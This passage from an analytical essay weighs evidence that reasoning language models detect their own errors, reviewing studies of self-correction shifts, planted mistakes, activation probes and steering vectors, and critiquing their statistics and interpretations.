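| Problem set | First answers right (R1-0528) | Final answers right (R1-0528) | Net share of first errors repaired (R1-0528) | Same share across all eight models |
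|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% | 29 to 67% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.4% | 82.6% | 19% | 12 to 28% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% | 2 to 10% |

The last two columns subtract any right answers that the model spoiled, so the true share of errors repaired is at least as high as shown. At face value, R1-0528 abandoned at least two thirds of its wrong first answers on MATH-500, a higher hit rate than the students achieved with their eye movements. However, human judges accepted only 94% of the answers that the second model extracted. A 6% error rate would be enough to produce 24 apparent errors in 500 traces, so some of these repairs may be cases where the second model misread the first answer and then read a later one correctly.

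On AIME, a difficult competition, the models may have doubted their wrong answers but found nothing better, so the low figures don't show that they failed to notice their errors. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning at its first answer, its average accuracy across the five sets fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the later reasoning was useful even though it rarely changed the answer.

The same paper does report what followed wrong answers in two smaller models, which the researchers trained on traces with different proportions of successful corrections. After a wrong answer, the next answer was right about 4 to 6% of the time, whatever the proportion. But without knowing how often a wrong answer followed a right one, we can't tell whether the models were sensitive to their errors or just occasionally changed their answers, whether right or wrong.

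### A million reasoning traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, analysed more than a million traces. They trained small versions of the language models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 by rewarding right answers, and tested them at regular intervals during training. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, attempted mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car. It tried every problem eight times at each of four temperatures. The larger models did only the mathematics.

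A trace counted as containing a "shift" only if it included a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially changed its plan. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human judges on 18 of 20 sample traces, though pairs of humans agreed only 70% of the time. The humans' instructions excluded small arithmetic fixes, so changing 112 to 102 might not have counted. The shifts weren't wholly spontaneous, because the instructions for the problems told the model to try again if it found a fault, and those for crosswords included a sentence beginning with "Wait".

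Across all three tasks, the smallest model was right in 2.6% of the traces with a shift and 16.4% of those without. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from the Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved anyway. The mathematics results are more informative. Shifts occurred in 2.65% of those traces, and the model was right in 14.4% of the traces with a shift and 32.7% of the rest.

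Bayes' rule turns these figures into the share of wrong traces that contain a shift:

P(shift | wrong) = P(wrong | shift) × P(shift) / P(wrong) = 0.856 × 0.0265 / 0.678 ≈ 3.3%.

The same calculation for right answers gives 1.2%. The paper doesn't report these rates, but its figures imply them for every model it tested.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift, among those finally wrong | Traces with a shift, among those finally right |
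|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, crosswords | 1.1% | 2.5% |

If we treat a shift as a signal that the final answer is wrong, the signal is better than chance for all five models on mathematics. The smallest model's d′ is about 0.43, compared with 0.25 in the 1,000-answer example. But it shifts so rarely that its AUROC is only 0.51, and 97% of its wrong traces contain no shift. It would count as monitoring itself on the permissive view, but not on any view that requires a high hit rate.

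On crosswords the direction reverses, and shifts are more common in traces that end in a correct answer, but this result is fragile. At the three lower temperatures the model was more accurate after a shift, while at the highest it was less accurate. The paper also gives two conflicting overall figures for the same number of crossword traces. In one, traces with shifts are 10.5 percentage points more accurate than traces without them, and in the other they are 6.2 points less accurate.

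The figures for DeepSeek-R1 also conflict. The main text gives the share of its mathematics traces containing a shift as at most 0.25%, but the tables give about 5%. If the lower figure is correct, R1's hit rate was at most about half a percent, rather than 8.3%. R1 also solved only about 54% of problems from a set on which Kang and colleagues found that a later version got 95.2% right at the first try. The instructions set a limit of 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the later version used about 2,200 on average before its first answer, so R1 may have had too little room to reason as it normally does.

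The word "wait" is a weaker sign of error than these rates suggest. In a separate comparison of detection methods, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted any trace containing a phrase like "wait", whether or not the model had changed its plan. By the same calculation, such phrases appeared in about 1.3% of the smallest model's wrong mathematics traces and 1.0% of its right ones. By contrast, shifts that GPT-4o accepted as real were about twice as common in wrong traces as in right ones.

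Some of this association reflects problem difficulty. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the accuracy gap in mathematics shrank from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3 for the smallest model and from 37.9 to 8.3 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. More than half of each gap therefore arose because shifts occurred more often on harder problems, but shifted attempts still succeeded clearly less often than other attempts at the same problem. For crosswords, the advantage shrank to 3.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

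Uncertainty doesn't explain the shifts well either. The researchers measured it by how evenly each model spread its probability over possible next words. When the smallest model was more uncertain, its attempts at a given problem were less likely to contain a shift in mathematics but more likely to in crosswords. Shifts also didn't become more helpful as training went on.

### Detection, repair and damage

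The dependence view requires a within-problem comparison, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro sorted the attempts by their final answers. A shift can change the final answer, so the result depends jointly on whether shifts followed errors, whether they corrected those errors, and whether they replaced right answers with wrong ones.

Of every 10,000 mathematics traces from the smallest model, about 265 contain a shift, of which 227 end with a wrong answer and 38 with a right one. If each of these traces already contained a tentative answer before the shift, very different mixes of right and wrong tentative answers could produce these totals.

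| What the model does | Shifts from a wrong answer | Shifts from a right answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects errors but repairs them badly | 265 | 0 | It repairs 38 wrong answers |
| Shifts without regard to errors | 178 | 87 | It repairs none and spoils 49 right answers |
| Shifts mostly when it is right | 38 | 227 | It repairs all 38 and spoils all 227 |

In the first history, every shift is a response to an error. In the second, the model is insensitive to its errors, but it changes more than half of the right answers it reconsiders to wrong ones. The third history seems very unlikely, though we can't rule it out from the final answers alone.

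Successful repairs can make a sensitive model look insensitive because they move flagged errors into the group of attempts that ended with a correct answer, as in the earlier example of 100 attempts at one problem. This could explain the crossword result, if that result is real. A solver can check a crossword answer by counting its letters, so the model may have been better at replacing answers that didn't fit. But a model whose shifts were unrelated to its errors could also show the crossword pattern if it repaired enough wrong answers by luck.

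d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for what they call formal "Aha!" moments. These are cases where earlier versions of a model had nearly always failed at a problem and had rarely shifted on it, and where attempts with a shift now did better than attempts in general. They were extremely rare. Since the definition requires improvement, however, a model that constantly noticed its mistakes and could never fix them would have no such moments at all.

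### Marking the answer before the revision

Recent papers have begun to record the answer a model held before it reconsidered. *AhaPro* (2026) uses Chinese rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for words. It defines the initial answer as the first one the model prefers and then examines. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong initial answers and replaced 6 of 101 right ones with wrong ones.

Any lasting change to a right answer makes it wrong, so the false-alarm rate for changed answers is about 6% (95% interval roughly 3 to 12%). The hit rate is at least 23% (roughly 16 to 32%), because the 23 corrections exclude any wrong answers that the model changed to other wrong answers. The samples are small, but the model seems to discriminate between its right and wrong answers, though it may partly be responding to difficulty.

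Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse on the same test. Excluding one correction that only substituted a closely related phrase, it corrected 3 of its 99 wrong answers and had no net gain over the 172 puzzles, so it must also have changed 3 of its 73 right answers to wrong ones. Its successful corrections are no evidence that it could tell its errors from its right answers, though it may have noticed errors that it couldn't fix. If two models from 2026 can differ this much on one task, results from older models are a poor guide to the frontier models of late 2026. The larger studies appeared no later than February 2026, and most of the models they tested are small or open.

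When a trace doesn't state an early answer, researchers can interrupt the model and make it give one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In 100 of 2,936 traces (3.4%), the model had a right answer early on and ended with a wrong one. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's smallest model, 2.3% of the mathematics traces had both a shift and a wrong final answer. If that model lost right answers at a similar rate, all of those traces could be cases where it had a right answer and lost it.

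*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measures the effect of each revision more directly, by estimating a small reasoning model's chance of reaching the right answer before and after it corrects itself. Most corrections made little difference, some lowered the chance of success, and a few raised it a lot. All the traces studied ended with a right answer, so the average benefit across traces in general is probably smaller. This method distinguishes helpful revisions from harmful ones much better than final answers do, but a revision can raise the chance of success even if the model hasn't detected an error, for instance by introducing a better approach to the problem.

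### Reconsidering on command

In another experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried their models again after the first attempt at every problem, adding a line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The line contained no information about whether the first answer was right, so the gain can't show that the line detected errors.

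The payoff inequality explains why it helped anyway. Going by the paper's counts, the second attempt repaired about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones. The trigger followed right and wrong answers alike, so h/f was 1. The right side of the inequality was only about 0.46, because there were roughly two wrong answers for each right one. Llama 3.1 8B started with more right answers, at 44.2%. It repaired 22% of its wrong answers and spoiled 37% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell to 40.0%.

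The second attempt may still have distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even though the line that triggered it did not. If the second attempt had been another try of the same quality, about as many answers should have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, because either attempt could equally well have come first. In mathematics, 50,574 of the smallest model's answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 went from right to wrong, so the second attempts were better than the first. The model may have found mistakes in its earlier work, or the added line may have made it more careful. On crosswords the counts were 5,380 and 5,004, close to what repetition alone would produce.

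*Room to Reconsider* (2026) provides more evidence that the reasoning after a trigger can matter more than the trigger. Small language models received objections to both right and wrong answers. Whether they mainly gave in or corrected themselves depended on how long their replies could be. Their internal states just before replying were the same whatever the limit, so the difference must have come from the reasoning that followed.

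d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also found that reconsidering helped most when the first attempt had been uncertain. In the most uncertain fifth of the smallest model's mathematics attempts, accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points in the rest. About 80% of the uncertain attempts were wrong, against 64% of the others. If we treat high uncertainty as an error signal, it has a hit rate of 24% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, which gives a d′ of about 0.47. That is close to the 0.43 for the model's own shifts, although the measure of uncertainty flagged far more attempts. The model's probabilities thus carried about as much information about its errors as its announced changes of plan did, and it seldom acted on that information by itself. As with the shifts, part of this association may reflect which problems were hard.

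### Changing course without words

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, report a much more favourable result for Huginn, a different kind of model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn passes its internal state repeatedly through the same layers before it answers, without needing to write out its reasoning. Its designers varied the number of passes during training, so researchers can read off the answer it would give after any pass.

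Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions, each with four options in 25 different orders, and followed its leading answer over 30 passes. They counted "backtracking" when one option led for at least three passes in a row, and another later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the others. (They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative difference.)

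In one example, the question says that starfish aren't fish and asks what they are. Huginn first favours "fish" and then moves to "echinoderm". In 72% of the cases where it backtracked, the option it abandoned was the wrong one closest in meaning to the question. The other two wrong options account for the remaining 22% and 6%, so either Huginn never backtracked from a right answer, or Cui and Ye left those cases out of the breakdown. If it never did, its backtracking had no false alarms.

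The new answer was right 52% of the time. Switching from a wrong option to a random one of the other three would give the right answer 33% of the time, so Huginn did better than chance if it always started from a wrong option. But we don't know its hit rate, because we don't know how often it settled on a wrong option early and kept it.

The 72% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Cui and Ye report that Huginn's first choice is typically the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. If most early leads belong to that option, most abandoned leads will too, even if the model is no more likely to abandon it than any other. To show that Huginn rejects tempting errors in particular, we would need to know how often it keeps each kind of early lead.

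Backtracking may also not be an error signal at all. A candidate may lead on election night until the cities report and then lose, though nobody has detected a mistake in the early votes. Similarly, Huginn's leading option may change because later passes bring in more information, without anything inside the model registering that the earlier option was wrong. This may not matter to someone who accepts any useful sensitivity to error, but someone who wants the change to depend on the error would need to know whether Huginn would have switched just as readily from an early lead that was right. Researchers could start by using the 25 orders of each question to compare cases in which the right option led early with cases in which a wrong one did.

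## Planted errors and error signals that models do not act on

The small models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied changed course in only a few per cent of the attempts that ended with a wrong answer. They may still have registered many more errors than they acted on, just as the students' brains seemed to register wrong eye movements that the students didn't report. Researchers have looked for such unused sensitivity by planting errors in models' work and by reading models' internal activations. People who agree about the findings can still disagree about whether a sensitivity that seldom affects a system's behaviour is self-monitoring.

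### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave language models the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the user only asked the question, and Tsui inserted the wrong answer into the model's own response and let the model continue. In the paper's example, the model corrected the mistake in the user's message but stopped without correcting the one in its own response.

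Tsui calls this difference a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's response) / (success rate with the error in the user's message),

where success means reaching the right final answer. A value of 0 means that the model does equally well in both cases, and a value of 1 means that it never succeeds when the error is in its own response. Across 14 open models, none of them used as a reasoning model, the average was 64.5%. The average success rates were as follows.

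| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's response | The same, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Grade-school word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui concludes that the models can correct these errors but usually don't begin to. He attributes this to their training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. Shifting the same model's activations towards the state it is in when it reads a user's message raised its success rate on word problems from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size made no difference.

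These results don't show how well the models detect errors, since a model that replies to a user may solve the problem from scratch. The models used many more words like "but" and "wait" when the error was in the user's message, so they probably noticed some of the errors. But every problem in the test contained an error, so the test can't measure a false-alarm rate. Tsui added "Wait" only after wrong answers, and the word might also have made the models abandon right ones.

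Tsui also collected mistakes that three of the models had made on their own and not corrected. When he presented these as a user's mistakes, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of their errors that they had the knowledge to catch. The true share may be even lower, because a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck, and he doesn't report how often that would happen. The models therefore seem to have a large unused capacity to correct planted errors but only a small one to correct their own.

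If models do have this capacity, its importance depends on which requirement we adopt. It doesn't help a model meet the permissive requirement, which concerns the signals a system actually produces. For a reliabilist, it could raise the relevant figure for word problems from 18% to 88%, but only if being able to catch an error counts as catching it. The example of the sleeping lifeguard suggests that it doesn't. The training experiment is encouraging for domain generality, because the model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics.

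The experiment doesn't test the dependence requirement, because Tsui changed whose error it appeared to be and not whether there was one.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own response. This could mean they notice their own errors, but his measure counts only final answers.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

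Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, checked the reasoning trace and the final answer separately. They had GPT-5 write the opening steps of a trace, ending in an arithmetic mistake, and let a reasoning model continue from there. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted step gave 3 + 4 as 6, and the model's reasoning continued from it to earnings of $20. But the model's final answer had Janet using seven eggs, selling nine and earning $18. The output contained no mention of the contradiction.

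On grade-school problems from a test called GSM8K, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output) reached the right answer without correcting the error in their reasoning trace in 55 to 78% of cases. They corrected the error in the trace in under 6%. On harder problems, they reached the right answer without correcting the trace in 41 to 59% of cases. Qwen3 4B corrected the error in its trace more often, in 43% of the grade-school problems and 82% of the harder ones.

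Tsui also tested the smallest R1 model, which reached the right answer in 60% of word problems with an error planted in its own response. In the experiment by Phan and colleagues, the model recovered silently in 55% of cases and openly in at most 6%. The planted errors were different, but the similar totals suggest that silent recovery could explain much of the reasoning models' success in Tsui's tests.

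Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. But a model could also get the right answer by redoing the calculation without comparing the two results, as a person might add up a bill twice and simply hand over the second total. Phan and colleagues tested two versions of this objection. To see whether the models had memorized the answers, they wrote new problems with different numbers, and the R1 models still recovered silently in about 70% of cases. To see whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the original question, they removed the question, and the rate fell only to between 41 and 67%.

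The second test doesn't rule out recalculation, because the trace still included the three eggs Janet eats and the four she bakes with. The model could add those numbers again without having noticed that the earlier sum was wrong. When Phan and colleagues made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", silent recoveries fell further, to between 32 and 63%, as we would expect if the models normally redo at least some of the work.

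The models recovered much less often from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report silent recoveries in at most 1.9% of ordinary runs, but most of those runs contained no error. Among the GSM8K runs in which the trace reached a wrong conclusion, the four models gave the right final answer in about 5 to 11%. They gave a wrong final answer in under 1% of the runs in which the trace reached a right conclusion. This is some evidence that the models are sensitive to natural errors, although a few mistakes by the automatic marker could produce rates this small.

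Recalculation could explain the gap between planted and natural errors. A model that redoes 3 + 4 will almost always get 7, but one that has misunderstood a problem will probably misunderstand it again. Detection could explain the gap too, since the same misunderstanding would make the mistake hard to recognize.

When recalculation is difficult, models may accept a wrong result. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, altered one digit in the 15-digit product of two large numbers and showed DeepSeek-R1 the altered trace as its own previous thought. R1 worked through the multiplication again and reached a final sum that should have given the right product, but wrote down the altered one. On a small set of word problems, R1 and two other models scored as completely misled, while o3-mini scored as completely resistant. The models date from early 2025 and the samples were tiny,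 but R1's answer shows that a model can redo the work and still fail to detect a contradiction.

Phan and colleagues also looked for detection in the models' activations. A probe they trained to distinguish silent recoveries from runs without a planted error was almost perfect. But only the silent recoveries had a wrong trace, so the probe might have been picking up the planted error's effect on the text. They therefore trained another probe on runs with planted errors, to classify whether the model recovered. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99 on grade-school problems. But it read the activations while the model was writing its final answer. When the model recovered, that answer was right and contradicted the trace. Otherwise it was wrong, usually because it repeated the trace. The probe could have picked up either difference even if the model hadn't detected the error.

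A third experiment provides better evidence of detection. Phan and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between silent recoveries and ordinary runs, which they call a critique vector. Adding this vector to Qwen3 4B's activations raised its rate of recovery from planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to just over 50%. Adding it also helped models find errors in solutions that people or other models had written, which recalculating one's own answer doesn't obviously explain. But it also made Qwen3 4B reject more correct solutions, so part of the effect may be a greater tendency to treat any solution as wrong.

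On the dependence view, recalculation isn't an error signal, because a model that always recalculates would have given the same final answer, $18, if the trace had correctly given 3 + 4 as 7. The error makes the answer contradict the trace, but the model needn't register the contradiction. To count as a signal, something in the model would have to change because the step was wrong, and Phan and colleagues haven't separated such a change from the other effects of a wrong trace.

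### What a probe can read

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for signals of natural errors. They trained probes on nine models' activations at the end of each written solution to predict whether the answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5 3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on new mathematics problems, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67. That confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. For the only reasoning model they tested, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's AUROC was 0.85.

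Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them. As further evidence, they report that a probe on Qwen2.5 3B's activations after the first step of a solution had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier using the words of that step.

However, a signal after the first step often can't reflect the error, because the model may not have made it yet. The signal may reflect only the problem's difficulty, and the rule that flagged every hard problem had an AUROC of up to 0.95.

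The word classifier's low score doesn't show that the errors were hidden either, because it counted words and could not check the reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the model calculates a week's milk by multiplying the daily amount by 30. It gives its answer full confidence and the probe flags it, but anyone reading the solution could see the mistake.

The paper also gives two different AUROCs for the probe at the end of the solution, 0.953 in one table and 0.800 in another, which is based on 89 solutions. Its statement that the first step provides 98% of the full performance uses the lower figure. With the higher figure, the share would be 83%.

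Yuan and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. They report the difference in probe scores as Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the corresponding AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. We can therefore compare the probes' performance across problems with their performance within the same problem.

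| Model | AUROC across problems | d within problems | Approximate AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-distilled 7B | 0.85 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The strongest result, for Qwen2.5 3B, falls from 0.96 to about 0.65, so most of that probe's success seems to come from telling problems apart, though some sensitivity to individual attempts remains. The paper's text gives the range of d for the models that weren't trained to reason as 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match its table.

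In the reasoning model, wrong attempts had slightly lower error scores than right ones. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.447). The p-value implies a 95% interval for d of roughly −1.1 to 0.5, so the model could have an effect almost as large as Qwen2.5 3B's, or none. Yuan and colleagues say their core finding still stands for this model, but the model's AUROC of 0.85 across problems could come entirely from differences in problem difficulty.

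An error signal can also work in only one subject. The mathematics probes for Qwen2.5 3B and 7B had an AUROC of about 0.55 on questions that test common sense. Probes trained on those questions did little better, scoring between 0.54 and 0.69 depending on the model and the test.

### Four failed attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the probes to improve the answers of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B:

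- They subtracted the probe's "error direction" from the model's activations while it worked. Accuracy rose by at most four percentage points, and the strongest version cost the smaller model six.
- They generated up to 12 attempts at each problem and chose the one with the lowest error score. This did about as well as choosing at random and worse than a majority vote.
- They asked the model to revise its answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by three points, and even revising only the wrong ones raised it by just one.
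- They replaced or blended the activations from wrong attempts with those from right ones. Blending them equally cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero because its output became incoherent.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", like a thermometer that can measure a fever but not cure it. The four failures don't establish this. In the attempt to choose among 12 answers, the researchers used the signal rather than the model, so it was another test of whether the probe could distinguish attempts at the same problem. If d were 0.55, choosing the answer with the lowest error score should be right roughly 80% of the time on a problem that the model solves 60% of the time. The probe's choice beat a random one by only six points for the smaller model and did two points worse for the larger. Some problems leave no room for a gain because every attempt is right or every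 attempt is wrong, but the result still suggests that the probe was not very sensitive to differences between attempts at the same problem.

The revision experiment mostly shows that the models were bad at repairing errors, since telling them exactly which answers were wrong hardly helped. The blending experiment shows that mixing activations from different attempts can break a model, but not what any particular signal normally does.

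Subtracting the error direction is an odd way to test for monitoring. If the direction indicates errors but doesn't cause them, removing it wouldn't reduce them, even if the model uses it to monitor itself. A better experiment would measure whether changing the signal made the model express less confidence or recheck its work more often. The model might also use the same information in a different form from the one the probe found. The tables for these interventions include only the two Qwen models, so they can't show whether the reasoning model used its signal.

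In one contrary result, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems with both right and wrong attempts. These percentages would fit a sample of 15 problems, in which case the improvement was only two more correct answers.

### Knowing that a trace failed, but not where

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (October 2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and 8B. Their probe predicted whether a trace's final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used 11 visible features of the trace, such as how often the model rechecked its work and how long its sentences were, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had chosen in advance. An outside observer could therefore have used these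 features to predict whether the answer was right almost as well as the probe did, without checking the mathematics.

The researchers also restarted each wrong trace from many points along it to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. The failures were of three kinds. In some, the model had almost no chance of solving the problem from the start. In others, it could still have recovered near the end but didn't. In the rest, it could have recovered at first, but its chance of doing so fell to almost nothing at a particular step.

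The researchers counted an error as missed if the probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right. In the 8B model, the probe missed 47% of the recoverable failures and 81% of those that became hopeless partway. It may have partly measured the model's uncertainty, which is probably higher when the model might still change its answer than when it is firmly on the wrong track. But a second probe, trained differently on the same activations, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order.

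If the model registers an error as it makes one, its activations might show which step ruined the trace. The researchers trained probes to find this step in the 4B model and compared them with a rule that guessed a late step based on the trace's length. On 2,289 traces, no single probe beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes did beat the rule under one of two training settings.

This is weak evidence that the models fail to register their errors. The researchers identified each critical step from a small number of restarts, and for about half of the traces, the activations they had stored for the final step came from an earlier one. The step that makes a trace hopeless also doesn't have to contain the first error, since a model can still recover from some mistakes. In the 8B model, however, the original probe's estimate that the answer would be right was lower at the critical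 step than at other steps at similar points in the trace, as we would expect if the signal responded to something going wrong there. The researchers didn't detect the same effect in the 4B model, where they had about a tenth as many traces for the comparison.

### Does an unused signal count?

Suppose a better probe could tell a model's wrong attempts from its right ones at the same problem, but the model still gave its wrong answers with complete confidence. One view is that the researchers, not the model, would be doing the monitoring. Similarly, a tree's rings carry information about past droughts, but the tree doesn't monitor droughts.

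A probe also reads a model's activations from outside, and researchers train it with labels that the model doesn't have. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same activations. One scored recoverable failures as more suspicious and the other scored them as less suspicious, so neither ranking is obviously the model's own. This doubt fits Shea's requirement that a correlation help explain how a system performs a task, and Agolli's distinction between information that a system merely contains and information that it uses.

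The opposing view is that monitoring can exist without control. A pianist who hears herself play a wrong note in a concert usually keeps playing, but she has still noticed the mistake. Similarly, a language model might learn from polished training examples never to write "wait" and still keep whatever internal state registers its errors. If monitoring required action, training a model not to express doubt would be enough to stop it monitoring itself, which seems wrong.

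I find this convincing as an argument against requiring revisions, but it doesn't show that a signal can count when nothing in the system responds to it. The pianist could mention the wrong note afterwards or practise the passage before her next concert, so her mistake is available to her and not only to someone scanning her brain. The early brain wave that followed the students' unreported errors is a harder case, because the students didn't slow down on the next trial. If nothing else in the brain responded to the wave, it would be like the tree rings.

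A reasonable compromise is to require that the signal affect the system in a way that makes sense as a response to an error, such as making it less confident or more likely to recheck, even if the final answer doesn't change. Requiring only that the signal have some effect would be too weak, because almost any activation in a neural network affects later ones. The experiment with the critique vector comes closest to showing a sensible response to an error, although the vector may also carry other effects of a wrong trace.

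The choice between counting unused signals and requiring some response changes the verdict on reasoning models more under some requirements than others.

| Requirement | If unused signals count | If the signal must affect what the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Easily met, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85 | Met by most of the models tested in mathematics, sometimes barely |
| Reliable | Much closer to being met, but the 8B model's probe still missed about half to four fifths of wrong traces | Not met by most small models on their own errors |
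| Domain-general | Unknown for reasoning models; weak transfer in two other models | Some support from planted errors in mathematics and logic |
| Dependent on the error | Not established; difficulty could explain most of the evidence | Best supported where models openly correct planted errors |

Behavioural tests provide stronger evidence of domain generality than probes do. In Tsui's tests, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 recovered from errors in its own response in 95% of problems about tracking shuffled objects and 69% of logic problems. It also recovered from errors in mathematics. The model may have made some of these recoveries by recalculating the answer, and the tests didn't include error-free versions of the responses, which would have revealed false alarms.

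Counting unused signals affects reliability most, because a probe can flag many errors that a model never revises. It affects dependence least, because a signal that follows the difficulty of the problem isn't a signal of error, whether or not the model uses it. The open corrections by Qwen3 4B are more promising because they followed a planted mistake, which the models often repaired in the trace itself. Researchers would still need to plant correct but equally unexpected steps as a control.
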